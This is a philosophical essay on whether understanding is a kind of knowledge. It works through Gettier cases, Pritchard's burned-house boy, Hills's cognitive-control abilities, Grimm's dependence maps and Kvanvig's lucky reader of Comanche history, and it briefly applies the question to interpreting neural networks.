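# Understanding, Knowledge and the Aim of Interpretation

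## What knowing, understanding and interpreting are

Philosophers distinguish knowing truths about a thing from understanding it, and they disagree about how deep the distinction goes. Someone might memorise many true sentences about a car engine, including its firing order, its compression ratio and the material of every gasket. A mechanic, by contrast, can say what will change if a part fails. If the fuel pump goes, for example, the engine will stall, though the starter motor will still turn it over. She can do much the same with an engine she has never seen before, and this ability is the mark of a mechanic's understanding in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) discusses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the similar example of a student who has memorised many textbook facts, and observes that it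 is much harder to imagine someone who understands a lot but knows hardly anything.

So understanding seems to need a good deal of knowledge, but it is less clear whether it needs anything else. The memoriser's list includes nothing about failing fuel pumps, so perhaps the mechanic simply knows more truths than he does, and more useful ones. Or perhaps the memoriser could memorise those sentences too and still not be a mechanic. Anyone who tries to interpret a person or a machine faces the same uncertainty, because they can also end up with a list of true statements and wonder whether interpretation requires anything more.

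### Knowledge and luck

Propositional knowledge is knowing that something is so, such as that the pump has failed or that it is raining. The object of this knowledge is a proposition, which a "that" clause expresses and which can be true or false. By the middle of the twentieth century, several philosophers had analysed propositional knowledge into three conditions. A person S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S has justification for believing that P.

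*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier 1963) shows that someone can meet all three conditions and still not know. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know either of these things. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he inferred it from a falsehood about Jones, and it is true because of coins he never counted. The case rests on two assumptions that most people grant, that one can be justified in believing something false and that justification carries over to whatever one correctly deduces from a justified belief.

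Gettier proposed no solution. Later epistemologists tried to add a fourth condition that would exclude this kind of luck, but they have not agreed on its wording. For most purposes, propositional knowledge can be roughly defined as justified true belief that is not true merely by luck. The imprecision still matters here, because some philosophers think that understanding is compatible with kinds of luck that rule out knowledge.

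### What people say they understand

The verb "understand" takes several kinds of complement, and Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, begins with three sentences about Mary. She understands that her class starts in an hour, which is usually called propositional understanding (or understanding-that). She understands why the coffee spilled, which is called understanding-why. She also understands the New York City subway system, which is called objectual understanding and means understanding a subject matter, a person or a system as a connected whole.

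Understanding-that is mostly uncontroversial. "Mary understands that her class starts in an hour" means roughly the same with "knows" in place of "understands", except that "understands" can sound more tentative, as if the speaker were open to correction. In *Types of understanding*, Baumberger (2011) identifies understanding-that with propositional knowledge, but denies that understanding-why and objectual understanding are forms of knowledge. The dispute is therefore about these last two. Baumberger rightly complains that the parties have not always compared understanding and knowledge of the same kind of thing. Some of the best-known arguments compare objectual understanding of a whole subject with propositional knowledge of a single fact, and any contrast between the two might reflect only the difference in scope.

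Grammar is a poor guide to which kind someone has in mind. "You understand why the global mean temperature has increased" can be rephrased as "You understand the causes of global warming" with little change in meaning, though a noun phrase replaces the "why" clause. The verb "know" is ambiguous too. Grimm points out that "Mary knows the subway system" may mean that she has ridden it, that she has read up on its history and routes, or something more demanding. When people say that Paul knows a lot about Congress but doesn't really know Congress, they mean that he lacks a sense of how its parts depend on one another. Used this way, "know" means something very close to "understand".

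The vocabulary of other languages gives anti-reductionism a little support. French separates *savoir* from *comprendre* and German *wissen* from *verstehen*, and the philosopher Alison Hills has collected similar pairs from Russian, Hebrew, Danish and Irish. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, calls the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. That seems about right, since a language can have separate words for a thing and a kind of that thing, as English does with "killing" and "murder".

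On Grimm's account, understanding-why and objectual understanding both involve grasping what depends on what. To understand why the cup spilled rather than staying upright is to see what made the difference, namely the knee that jostled the table. To understand the subway, a much larger system than the spill, is to see how a great many things in it make a difference to one another.

### The thing understood and the means of understanding it

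A visitor can use a good map of Midtown Manhattan to understand how the streets are laid out. The epistemologist John Greco calls the streets the object of her understanding and the map its vehicle, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts. Theories, models, diagrams and mental pictures can all be vehicles. Any of them can also become an object, as when someone studies how a map uses colour, though people rarely use maps for that purpose.

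Understanding a representation is different from understanding the world by means of it. Phlogiston was a nonexistent substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Baumberger observes that a historian can understand phlogiston theory perfectly well, but nobody can understand combustion in terms of it. One can understand a representation that is inaccurate or that one does not accept. To understand the world by means of a representation, on his view, one must commit oneself to it, and it must be broadly correct. It is therefore a mistake to assume that someone who follows every step of an explanation of a friend's behaviour, or of a computer's output, understands the behaviour or the output, since they have so far understood only the explanation.

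Most writers hold that the object of understanding consists of relations, but they disagree about where those relations are. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim distinguished explanatory internalism from explanatory externalism. Suppose a metal bar has rusted. According to the internalist, a person who understands why grasps a relation among the contents of their own beliefs, in which the statement that the bar rusted follows from a statement about the damp air and the bar's composition, together with a law connecting these with rust. The externalist thinks the person grasps a relation in the world, the damp causing the rust, which would hold even if nobody had any beliefs about it. Michael Strevens combines the two views, holding that a deduction of the right kind mirrors the causal process, so that a person grasps the process by grasping the deduction.

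Pure internalism has difficulty with well-organised error. A careful conspiracy theorist's beliefs may support one another well, and if understanding were only a matter of grasping how they relate, he would understand a great deal. An internalist has to add that the beliefs must be true, and some do. Externalism has difficult cases too. Grimm notes that people understand Greek mythology, which has no concrete system behind it, and that we can call someone's understanding of a subway inaccurate, though it makes no sense to call the subway itself inaccurate. He therefore leans towards saying that the object of understanding is an abstract representation. Greco's distinction between the object and the vehicle of understanding weakens both arguments. An inaccurate understanding can be one with an inaccurate vehicle, and the object studied by a student of mythology can be a representation, namely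 a body of stories. However, the terminology is not settled. In *Education and the Transmission of Understanding* (2018), Greco himself lists maps, graphs and models among the objects of understanding.

### From Greek *episteme* to 2003

"Epistemology" comes from the Greek *episteme*, and most people define it as the theory of knowledge. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, reports that several scholars think "understanding" would translate the Greek word better. On the classicist Julia Annas's reading of Plato, someone with *episteme* has a systematic grasp of things and not just a collection of truths. For Aristotle, they must grasp the cause of a thing, where "cause" covers more than it does in modern English. Greco gives an example in Aristotle's manner, in which a house burned down because there was an explosion, because it was made of wood, and because the owner wanted the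 insurance money. Each explanation cites something the fire depended on. Greco updates Aristotle by defining understanding as systematic knowledge of such dependence relations, including mathematical and conceptual ones.

Both sides can appeal to *episteme*. If it was understanding, then epistemology began with understanding and later neglected it. But Hannon counts Aristotle as perhaps the most prominent defender of the view that understanding is a type of knowledge, namely knowledge of causes. *Episteme* also doesn't exactly match the modern notion of understanding. Plato and Aristotle reserved it for an exceptional achievement that reached the basic elements of reality or first principles, whereas the modern notion includes everyday cases, such as understanding why the coffee spilled.

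Later philosophers turned to questions about individual claims, such as whether I know that I have two hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia conjectures that ancient scepticism may have prompted this shift by challenging individual claims to knowledge, or that the European wars of religion may have done so by making it urgent to sort good claims from bad, one at a time.

In the philosophy of science the neglect was deliberate. Carl Hempel, who did much to make explanation a respectable topic in the mid-twentieth century, took a scientific explanation to be an argument whose premises are laws and initial conditions and whose conclusion is the event to be explained. Understanding had no place in his analysis. Friedman (1974) quotes his remark that expressions like "comprehensible" "do not belong to the vocabulary of logic", since they concern psychology. Hempel's worry was a serious one. A worthless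 explanation can relieve someone's puzzlement when a correct one does not, so the feeling of having understood is weak evidence of an explanation's quality.

Friedman answered that a psychological element does not make a state merely subjective. Knowledge includes belief, which is psychological, yet few people conclude that knowledge is merely subjective. He also argued that Hempel's account is incomplete, because the fact that one statement follows from another does not show how an explanation makes the world more intelligible. His point about subjectivity is a good objection to inferring "subjective" from "psychological", but it does not refute Hempel's observation that people can feel they understand when they do not.

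Epistemologists returned to the subject at the end of the century. Catherine Elgin argued in the 1990s that much of what science and art achieve makes sense as a pursuit of understanding but not as a pursuit of knowledge. Linda Zagzebski thought that a theory of intellectual excellence concerned only with knowledge was one-sided. In *Recovering Understanding* (2001), she proposed that understanding is the comprehension of structures that are not propositional. Her examples include automobiles, pieces of music and a person's character, so on her view understanding an engine and understanding a friend are the same general sort of state. Jonathan Kvanvig argued in a 2003 book that understanding is worth more than any of its parts, such as truth or justification, but that the same is not true of knowledge. Part of his case draws on the Gettier problem. As the commentator Adeel explains it, any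 fourth condition strong enough to keep luck out of knowledge is so convoluted that it cannot explain why knowledge should be worth more than justified true belief.

Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, found that philosophers of science almost all believed understanding is a species of knowledge, while almost every major epistemologist who had considered the matter believed it is not. Reductionism is the view that understanding is just knowledge of the right kind. It is attractive because someone who understands an event must apparently accept a correct account of it and have reasons for that account, and these conditions look like the belief, truth and justification that make up knowledge. Anti-reductionists have disputed each of these parallels, and some add that understanding involves an ability, grasping, that knowledge does not require.

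### Attitudes, dispositions and networks

Interpretation here means explaining what a person or system does by saying what it believes, wants, means or represents. Suppose Anna walks to the corner shop, tries the door and turns back. An interpreter might say that she wanted milk and believed the shop was open. Belief and desire are propositional attitudes, which are states directed at something that can be true or false. Believing that the shop is open, hoping that it is and fearing that it isn't are different attitudes to much the same proposition.

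An interpreter may also mention Anna's dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to act, feel or think in certain ways under certain conditions. Glass is fragile even when no one has dropped it, and Anna may be impatient even while she is asleep. Because a disposition concerns what would happen under conditions that may never arise, even a complete record of what Anna has done so far would not be enough to establish which dispositions she has.

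Some of the systems people now try to interpret are artificial neural networks. Such a network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. It represents the photograph as numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the process with its own weights. The weights stay fixed while a trained network runs, but the intermediate results, called activations, vary with the input. An automatic procedure sets the weights during training. It runs the network on many examples, measures how far its outputs are from a target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The engineers choose the target and the procedure, but may know little about how the resulting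 weights produce the outputs.

An engineer with access to the network can be in a more extreme version of the memoriser's position. She can print out every weight and, for a given photograph, every activation. She can then have complete and well-founded knowledge of those numbers and still have no idea why the network's output was "dog". A reductionist will say that she lacks only knowledge of which numbers made the difference and how, while an anti-reductionist will say that she could accept those further truths one by one and still not see how they fit together.

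One question is whether understanding is a kind of knowledge or something distinct from it. Another is whether an interpreter must arrive at true statements about what Anna believes or what a network represents, or must grasp how these beliefs or representations depend on one another. That grasp would have to be good enough to say what Anna would have done if she had thought the shop was shut.

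## Knowing why a house burned down without understanding it

A family comes home to find that their house has burned down. The fire officer tells the father that faulty wiring caused the fire, and when his young son asks why the house burned down, the father passes this on. The boy believes him. He has heard the truth from a reliable source, in words he knows, so he seems to know why it happened. Duncan Pritchard, the philosopher who devised the example, agrees that the boy knows why the house burned down but denies that he understands why. His reason, quoted in Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, is that the boy "has no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire".

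The boy is a harder case for reductionists than someone who has failed to put two facts together. Grimm imagines a father who knows that his son has hives, is struggling to breathe and has just eaten peanuts, but who doesn't connect the symptoms with the peanuts. This father doesn't understand why his son is ill. But he also doesn't know that his son is ill because he ate peanuts, and a reductionist can say that this knowledge is all he lacks. The boy does know the corresponding truth about the fire. If he still doesn't understand, then understanding why something happened takes more than knowing that it happened because of such-and-such.

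One might doubt that the boy knows even this much. Perhaps he repeats "faulty wiring" without knowing what it means, or believes only that whatever his father just said is true. Pritchard can stipulate that the boy knows that wires run through the walls to the lamps and that "faulty" means broken. However, Grimm suspects that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to really believe a "because" claim without also believing that a change in the cause would have changed the effect. If so, the boy already sees that the house would probably still be standing if the wiring had been sound. Pritchard therefore needs a boy who knows enough to believe what his father says but too little to understand it, and it is not obvious that such a boy is possible.

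### Hills and cognitive control

Alison Hills thinks that there is. On her view, someone who understands why a thing is so has the relation between the thing and its reason under their control, and can do things with it. She calls this cognitive control, and she lists six abilities that it involves. Applied to the fire, they are as follows:

1. *Following someone else's explanation.* The father might add that a worn wire sparked inside a wall and set light to the timber. The boy will not follow this if he has no idea that wires can spark.
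2. *Explaining the thing in one's own words.* The boy can say "faulty wiring", but if his friends ask what he means he can only say it again.
3. *Inferring the effect from the cause.* If the boy heard that some house had faulty wiring, he might say that it could burn down. He would be relying on the one case he has heard of.
4. *Inferring a similar effect from a similar cause.* A frayed lamp cord lies against a curtain. The boy can't tell whether this resembles the faulty wiring in the way that matters, or whether a cracked water pipe does.
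5. *Giving the cause when one knows the effect.* Here the boy succeeds. Asked why the house burned down, he answers correctly.
6. *Giving a similar cause for a similar effect.* In the remains of a burnt-out shed there is a damaged extension lead, along with a rake and some flowerpots. The boy has no reason to pick out the lead.

The boy has the fifth ability and a weak form of the third. Hills's example, which Grimm sets beside Pritchard's, is a moral one. Someone accepts from a trustworthy authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer under modern farming. If asked about fish, or about animals that live under better conditions, she may have no answer. On Hills's view, she knows why eating meat is wrong, supposing that it is, but does not understand why.

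These abilities may seem to require people to be too articulate. Someone who saw a jug fall may understand why there is milk on the floor even if he can neither speak nor write. Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, replies to a similar case that the man must at least be able to explain the milk to himself. That seems a fair reading of Hills's second ability too, since the boy can speak but lacks an explanation.

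A more serious reductionist objection is that each of the boy's failures looks like ignorance of some fact. The boy can't follow the longer explanation because he doesn't know that wires spark, and he passes over the extension lead because he doesn't know that it carries electricity. Someone could tell him these facts, so Hills needs a reason to think that he might still fail after hearing and believing them all.

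### What the fire depended on

Grimm offers such a reason, though he uses it to defend the view that understanding is knowledge. In his 2005 dissertation, *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, he describes grasping as the ability to manipulate a connection between two things, which means anticipating how a change in one would change the other. His later work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, develops this idea with dependence maps, which psychologists use to model how people represent causes. A dependence map consists of variables that can take different values, with an arrow running from each variable to whatever depends on it directly. A small map of the fire might look like this:

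```
faulty wiring (W) ---> spark (S) ---+
                                    |
                                    +---> fire (F)
                                    |
                   dry timber (T) --+
```

Let each variable be 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that the wiring is the only thing in the house that could produce a spark, and that a spark starts a fire whenever the timber is dry. Then S = W and F = S × T. On the day of the fire W and T were both 1, so S was 1 and F was 1.

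Someone who can use this map can say what would have happened if things had been different. With sound wiring, W is 0, so there is no spark and no fire. With damp timber, T is 0, and the house survives even though the wire sparks. A safety switch that cuts the power in time holds S at 0 while W stays at 1, so there is no fire despite the faulty wiring. If the wiring is sound but a workman's grinder throws a spark onto the timber, S is 1 even though W is 0, and the house burns down.

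The boy has at most a map with a single arrow, from wiring to fire. With it he can answer the question about sound wiring, but not the questions about damp timber and the safety switch, because neither is on the map. If he relied on it in the case of the grinder, he would wrongly conclude that the house was safe.

Copying the larger map into the boy's notebook would not give him the ability to use it. Grimm calls such maps "mobile" because their variables have no fixed values, and he thinks that a mind that takes one up properly must be mobile too, able to change one value and follow the consequences through the others. This ability is fallible. He points out in the dissertation that astrologers and conspiracy theorists also think they see how things depend on one another, and that the quality of a person's background beliefs largely determines whether they have grasped a real dependence.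 A boy who thought that wires carry fire as pipes carry water would form a coherent map that gave him wrong answers.

Grimm uses an example from arithmetic to argue that the ability doesn't consist in believing more truths. If I learn from a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293, I know a necessary truth, but I may not see that it could not have been false. It doesn't help if someone trustworthy tells me that the sum is *necessarily* 293, since I can accept that on their word too. The underlying point comes from Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but will not draw the conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the others are true then so is the conclusion, but the Tortoise still doesn't draw it. Seeing that a conclusion follows is therefore different from accepting one more premise. In the same way,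 the boy could accept "F = S × T" and the meaning of each letter, and never work out what would happen if the timber were damp.

Grimm nevertheless counts what the boy lacks as knowledge. On what he calls the propositional model, to know the cause of the fire is to know *that* the house burned down because of the wiring. On the modal model, which he prefers, it is to know *of* the wiring and the fire how they are related, and so to see how a change in the wiring would affect the fire. Like Greco, he includes dependence that is not causal, as when a painting's beauty depends on its colours. Grimm is a reductionist, but he concedes much of what Hills wanted, since he thinks the boy lacks an ability that does not consist in accepting any list of truths. If this ability can count as knowledge, Hills and Grimm disagree more about the meaning of "knowledge" than about the boy.

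### What more knowledge would give the boy

Other reductionists concede less. Carroll's dialogue shows that people need both premises and an ability to infer from them, but everyone who knows anything by inference has that ability, so it may not be special to understanding. Emily Sullivan argues along these lines that ordinary knowledge already involves abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her argument with a traffic light. A driver knows that the light is red only if she would have got the colour right had it been green. Her belief must be responsive to how things might have been, even though what she knows is an ordinary proposition.

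This is a good reply to anyone who argues that understanding must differ from knowledge simply because it involves abilities, but it doesn't help with the boy's case. His belief is responsive in the same way as the driver's, since his father would have said "a cigarette" if the officer had found that a cigarette was to blame. The driver's ability gets her to the right belief, while the abilities the boy lacks are for using a belief he already has.

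Kareem Khalifa tries to connect the two. He accepts that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", because people exercise them whenever they test explanations against one another. To learn that faulty wiring had caused the fire, for example, the fire officer had to rule out arson and a dropped cigarette by working out what she would have found in each case. Arson might have left traces of petrol, and a cigarette would probably have started the fire in the furniture, whereas faulty wiring would have started it inside a wall. Someone who comes to know an explanation this way can answer many of the what-if questions, so there is no need to credit her with a separate faculty of grasping.

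Khalifa holds that someone understands better why something happened if they know more of what correctly explains it, including how the explanations fit together, or if their grasp of an explanation is closer to the one a scientist would have after testing it. The boy does poorly on both measures, but he still understands a little. Paulina Sliwa, who equates understanding why something is so with knowing why, agrees. Both can explain why Pritchard's verdict is tempting, since people often say that someone doesn't understand something when they mean that he doesn't understand it well.

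The boy and the officer both know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring, yet she understands the fire much better than he does. Reductionists who accept that understanding comes in degrees therefore have to say which further knowledge counts. Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, gives the most explicit answer. He is concerned with objectual understanding, which in this case means understanding the fire as a whole. For Kelp, someone understands the fire maximally if their knowledge of it is fully comprehensive and as well connected as it could be, and other people understand it better the closer they come to this.

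Connection matters to Kelp because a person might learn every truth about the fire from a different informant and never put any of them together. Knowledge is well-connected when a person holds some beliefs on the basis of others in a way that reflects which truths really explain or support which. Kelp then gives a sufficient condition for one person, A, to understand a thing better than another person, B. Write β for a person's set of beliefs about the thing, κ for the knowledge of it that affects how well they understand it, and γ for the grounding relations among the things they know. A understands it better than B if

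β(B) ⊆ β(A), κ(B) ⊂ κ(A) and γ(B) ⊆ γ(A).

In words, A believes and has connected everything that B has, and knows everything B knows and something more. The condition correctly ranks the officer (A) above the boy (B), but it applies to few pairs of people. Suppose the boy also believes that a dragon helped the fire along. Then his beliefs are no longer a subset of the officer's, so the condition doesn't rank the two, though she plainly still understands the fire better. Kelp himself says that the condition is far from a full account of degrees of understanding.

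He adds that to understand something outright, a person must come close enough to the top of the scale to perform whatever tasks the context calls for. Primary school teachers discussing an exam might be right to say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, while a committee appointing a professor of biology would be right to deny it. Similarly, "He understands why we had to move" may be true of the boy when said at the kitchen table, although nobody at the insurer's inquiry would say that he understands the fire. Pritchard and Sliwa may therefore disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind.

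Kelp asks whether the person could perform the tasks *if* they also had the skills needed, which makes the skills separate from the understanding. Hills would reject this qualification. If an officer had a head injury, she might keep all her well-connected knowledge of the fire but no longer be able to work out what would have happened had the wiring been different. Kelp would have to say that she still understands the fire but has lost the skill of applying that understanding, whereas Hills would say that she has lost a good part of the understanding itself. Hills's description seems more natural to me, though Kelp could ask whether knowledge she can't use in this way is still well-connected.

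Hannon is less willing to say that children understand a little. He proposes that people use "understands" to pick out good explainers, people who are useful to ask a "why" question. He is inclined to regard it as a courtesy when someone says that a small child has some understanding of photosynthesis because she thinks that sunlight is the flower's food. But he says this about children who can't formulate even a rough explanation to themselves, and the boy can. The boy is even a useful informant for an electrician, who needs to hear only "faulty wiring". He turns out to be a poor explainer when someone asks a further question, and Hannon agrees that how good an explainer must be depends on the audience.

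### Litmus paper and onions

Pritchard and Hills have agreed so far, but Pritchard requires some conception of how the cause produces the effect, while Hills requires a set of abilities. The philosopher Bradford Skow's litmus paper example separates the two requirements. Blue litmus paper turns red in acid. Suppose that Rosa, who has never studied chemistry, dips a strip into a beaker of acid and sees it turn red. She knows why it turned red, namely because she put it in acid. She also knows that it would have stayed blue in plain water and that a second strip would turn red in the same beaker. If a strip turned red in an unlabeled beaker, she would say that the beaker contained acid.

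Rosa has almost everything on Hills's list, but she has no idea how acid changes the colour of a dye, so by Pritchard's standard she lacks understanding, as the boy does. She would be right to say that she doesn't understand why acid turns litmus red in general, but it is much less clear that she fails to understand why *this strip* turned red. Similarly, the boy certainly doesn't understand why faulty wiring causes fires, and Pritchard's verdict may be appealing partly because we hear it as a verdict about that general connection.

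Grimm gives the example of chopping an onion. His eyes water, and he thinks he understands why, because he knows that the onion is responsible and that the time of day and the colour of his shirt are not. A chemist could say which sulphur compounds escape into the air as he chops, so she would also know that another vegetable containing them would have the same effect and that an onion bred without them would not. Grimm concludes that he understands why his eyes are watering and that the chemist understands it better. If understanding required the chemistry, he asks, why would it not also require the underlying physics? Very few people would then understand why anything happens.

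That reply to Pritchard is too quick. He asks for *some* conception of how the cause works, so he can require one deeper level of explanation without requiring every level. But he still needs to say why even one is necessary. The officer knows that sparks ignite dry timber and may know nothing about the chemistry of combustion. If she can understand the fire without knowing how a spark ignites timber, it is odd that Rosa can't understand the colour of her strip without knowing how acid affects a dye.

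I think the litmus paper and onion examples count against Pritchard's requirement but leave Hills's more or less intact. Grimm and Rosa can predict, compare cases and say what would have made a difference, while the boy can do very little of this. The reductionist can also explain the contrast by saying that Rosa knows a generalisation about acid and litmus, whereas the boy has heard about one fire.

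### Telling someone why

The boy got his knowledge by testimony, by taking his father's word. Understanding may be harder to get this way. If a traveller asks when the next train arrives and someone who knows says "4:15", the traveller then knows it too. A teacher who understands Type II diabetes can be much less confident that her students will understand it after she has explained it. The classicist Myles Burnyeat held that expressing one's understanding does not normally impart it to others in the way that expressing one's knowledge can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two possible explanations. According to Zagzebski, a person can only see how things fit together first hand. According to Hills, understanding is an ability, and abilities, such as swimming, are generally hard to pass on by telling.

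Hills uses this to explain why it can seem odd to defer to someone else on a moral question. It is strange to believe that eating meat is morally wrong purely because someone said so, though it is not strange to believe a doctor who says it harms one's arteries. Hills thinks the moral case is strange because people want understanding on moral questions, and taking someone's word doesn't provide it.

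An obvious objection to Zagzebski's explanation is that belief is first-hand too. The father can't believe something for his son, yet the boy can still come to know it by taking his father's word. Critics also point to cases in which understanding seems to pass easily from one person to another. When someone arrives late for a meeting and says "traffic", everyone at the table immediately understands why. Grimm attributes this to the listeners already having the right conceptual scaffolding. Some reductionists go further and hold that anyone who learns a cause by testimony has at least a low degree of understanding. On that view, the boy got some understanding from his father along with the knowledge.

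Everybody at the meeting in the traffic case already understood how traffic delays people, and needed only to hear which of the usual causes had been at work. Similarly, if the father says "faulty wiring" to an electrician, she will understand at once why the house burned down, though she hears the same words the boy heard. The traffic case therefore leaves open whether anyone can convey this background understanding to a person who lacks it just by telling them. Teachers do get it across eventually, but they use diagrams, exercises and questions about new cases, which look more like training an ability than like telling someone a fact.

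### The tides and the tumble-dryer

The boy's position is also an unsatisfying place to stop inquiring, and Pritchard bases an argument on this. Suppose you learn from a reliable source that the moon's gravitational pull causes the tides. You now know why the tides rise and fall, but Pritchard says you will probably keep asking questions until you grasp how the moon's pull and the sea's movement are related. If inquiry naturally continues past knowledge of the cause and ends with understanding, then inquirers are seeking understanding.

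The observation about curiosity is plausible, but a reductionist can describe it differently. In his 2005 dissertation, Grimm argues that people ask why something is so when they sense that it might have been otherwise, and that they want to know what the difference depends on. The boy may want to know why his house burned down and the one next door didn't. "Faulty wiring" answers that question. If he then asks how a wire can set a wall on fire, he may be starting a second inquiry rather than continuing the first. An insurer who wanted only to settle the claim might stop at the officer's report without feeling that anything was missing. Pritchard could reply, perhaps correctly, that the insurer is not really curious about the fire, but then his claim is only about curious inquirers, not inquiry in general. Even a curious person who keeps asking might be looking for more knowledge, as Khalifa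 would expect.

Pritchard also thinks that understanding why something is so is worth more than merely knowing why. He argues that understanding-why always involves a strong cognitive achievement, and that such achievements are valuable for their own sake. He defines a strong cognitive achievement as a success that either overcomes some obstacle or takes considerable ability. Much of the knowledge people get from testimony does not qualify, because most of the credit belongs to whoever told them, who in the case of the fire is the officer.

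Carter and Gordon dispute this argument in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*. Their best-known counterexample is a tumble-dryer that won't start. Its owner looks behind it, sees that it is unplugged, and now understands why it won't start, though she faced no significant obstacle and almost anyone could have done the same. They think the special value Pritchard has in mind belongs only to objectual understanding.

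This is a strong objection to the claim about achievement. It is weaker against the claim about inquiry, since an inquiry can aim at understanding and still end in ten seconds. The dryer is also a poor case for telling which of the two states the owner was after, because she reaches both at once. She already knows that dryers run on electricity that comes through the plug. A child who didn't know what plugs are for could learn from his father that the dryer won't start because it is unplugged, and still have as many questions as the boy had about the wiring.

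## Whether a lucky reader can understand Comanche history

The boy whose house burned down seems to know why it happened without understanding why. Jonathan Kvanvig thinks someone can also understand a subject without knowing about it. In his 2003 book he imagines a reader who learns from a history book how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America. Everything she believes about the subject is true, she sees how the facts bear on one another, and she can answer any question about them from memory. But most other books on the Comanche are full of errors, and she had no reason to prefer this one. Because her beliefs could so easily have been false, Kvanvig thinks they don't amount to knowledge, but he thinks she still understands the subject.

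Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, in *Folk Attributions of Understanding* (2018), set out his argument roughly as follows:

1. Knowing a body of information involves knowing a number of the truths that make it up.
2. Knowing a truth requires a connection between mind and world that is not accidental.
3. Understanding a body of information does not require such a connection.
4. So understanding a body of information does not require knowing it, and is not a species of knowledge.

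Premise 1 is plausible, and premise 2 is the lesson usually drawn from Gettier's cases. The dispute is mostly about premise 3, which Kvanvig supports with a theory as well as with Rebecca's case. He says that knowledge and understanding both require true beliefs, but knowledge also requires the right link between those beliefs and the facts, while understanding requires the person to put her information together in the right way. She does this in her own mind, wherever the information came from.

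In 2009 Kvanvig described a more extreme case of luck, in which the book is full of errors and the reader's dyslexia miraculously turns them all into truths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that even this reader could come to understand the Comanche, provided that her beliefs fit her evidence.

### What a reader can tell from the inside

Linda Zagzebski had already gone further in one respect, holding that people can know something without knowing that they know it, but can't understand something without understanding that they understand it. Understanding is a matter of seeing connections, and a person seems to be aware of what she sees. If Zagzebski were right, whether Rebecca understands Comanche history could hardly depend on who wrote her book.

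Grimm replies with the example of a refrigerator that has stopped working. You find the light off and the inside warm, notice that the cord is unplugged, and think you understand why it stopped. In fact it short-circuited, and someone unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. You don't understand why it stopped, though you feel just as you would if you did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people sensibly ask "Am I understanding this correctly?", which would be an odd question if they could always tell.

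Kvanvig can agree about the refrigerator, because he requires true beliefs, but agreeing makes his theory less appealing. Whether Rebecca understands now depends partly on whether her book is accurate, which she can't tell by reflection alone. She also can't tell this way how the book came to be accurate, so it isn't obvious why that should make no difference to whether she understands, and Kvanvig has to rely on the case itself being persuasive.

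### A dog, a chestnut and an invented history

Grimm describes cases in which luck seems to prevent understanding. In one, the CIA slips a drug into Albert's coffee that makes him hallucinate his dog bumping the table and knocking a vase to the floor. By coincidence, the dog is doing exactly that in front of him. Albert's beliefs are true and he connects them correctly, but Grimm thinks Albert still doesn't understand why the vase fell, since he might as easily have hallucinated a cat.

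In another case, Becky watches a blacksmith strike a chestnut on an anvil and correctly concludes that the blow shattered it. Usually the blacksmith heats the anvil until the chestnuts explode by themselves, and for fun he times his hammer to graze each one as it explodes. This time he forgot to heat the anvil. Becky would have been wrong about almost any other chestnut in the shop. Grimm compares her to a driver who looks at the only real barn in an area full of fake barn fronts. Most epistemologists deny that the driver knows it is a barn, and Grimm thinks that, for the same reason, Becky does not understand why the chestnut shattered.

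Grimm then asks where the luck comes into Rebecca's case. If the author of her book invented everything and happened to be right, Grimm thinks that she would understand no more than the author did. He also imagines a "swampbook", which lightning creates out of swamp muck and which happens to be accurate. Its readers might understand the story in it, or some merely possible tribe, but not the actual Comanche. A reader of the swampbook can meet Baumberger's two conditions, commitment and broad correctness, so Grimm is in effect adding a third, that the representation must not be correct by accident.

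Alternatively, the book is a good one by a careful expert, in a library of bad ones. Grimm is willing to grant that Rebecca understands in this case, but he argues that she also knows. He borrows an example from John Hawthorne in which six children each pick a book at random, and only one book correctly gives Vienna as the capital of Austria. When Hawthorne asks people which child knows the capital, they choose the one with that book. Grimm adds that if Rebecca had just read and believed twenty books of lies on other subjects, we would be less inclined to credit her with either knowledge or understanding of the Comanche. His argument requires only that our judgments about knowledge and understanding change together.

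Hawthorne's example may support Grimm less than he hopes. Hawthorne also remarks that if you had bet that a child didn't know the capital, you would pay up on learning that the child believed it was Vienna, even if you suspected that the child's informant was a habitual liar. This suggests that people sometimes use "knows the capital" to mean little more than "has the right answer". If so, their verdict about the child with the good book is weak evidence that someone can have knowledge despite this kind of luck.

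### Two fire officers

Duncan Pritchard agrees with Grimm about bad sources and with Kvanvig about good sources in bad surroundings. He illustrates the difference with a house fire. The father, who knows how faulty wiring can start a fire, looks for someone to tell him what happened.

In one variant, the father asks an impostor in a fire officer's uniform, who makes up a story about faulty wiring to deceive him. By chance, the wiring was to blame. Pritchard calls this Gettier luck, because a coincidence makes up for what went wrong in the father's inquiry. Pritchard says the father neither knows nor understands why the house burned down.

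In the other variant he asks a real fire officer, who tells him what she found. He doesn't know that everyone else at the scene is only dressed as a fire officer and would have given him a plausible but false account. This is environmental luck, in which nothing goes wrong but something easily could have. Pritchard thinks that the father, like the driver among the fake barns, lacks knowledge because of this luck, but that he still understands why the house burned down.

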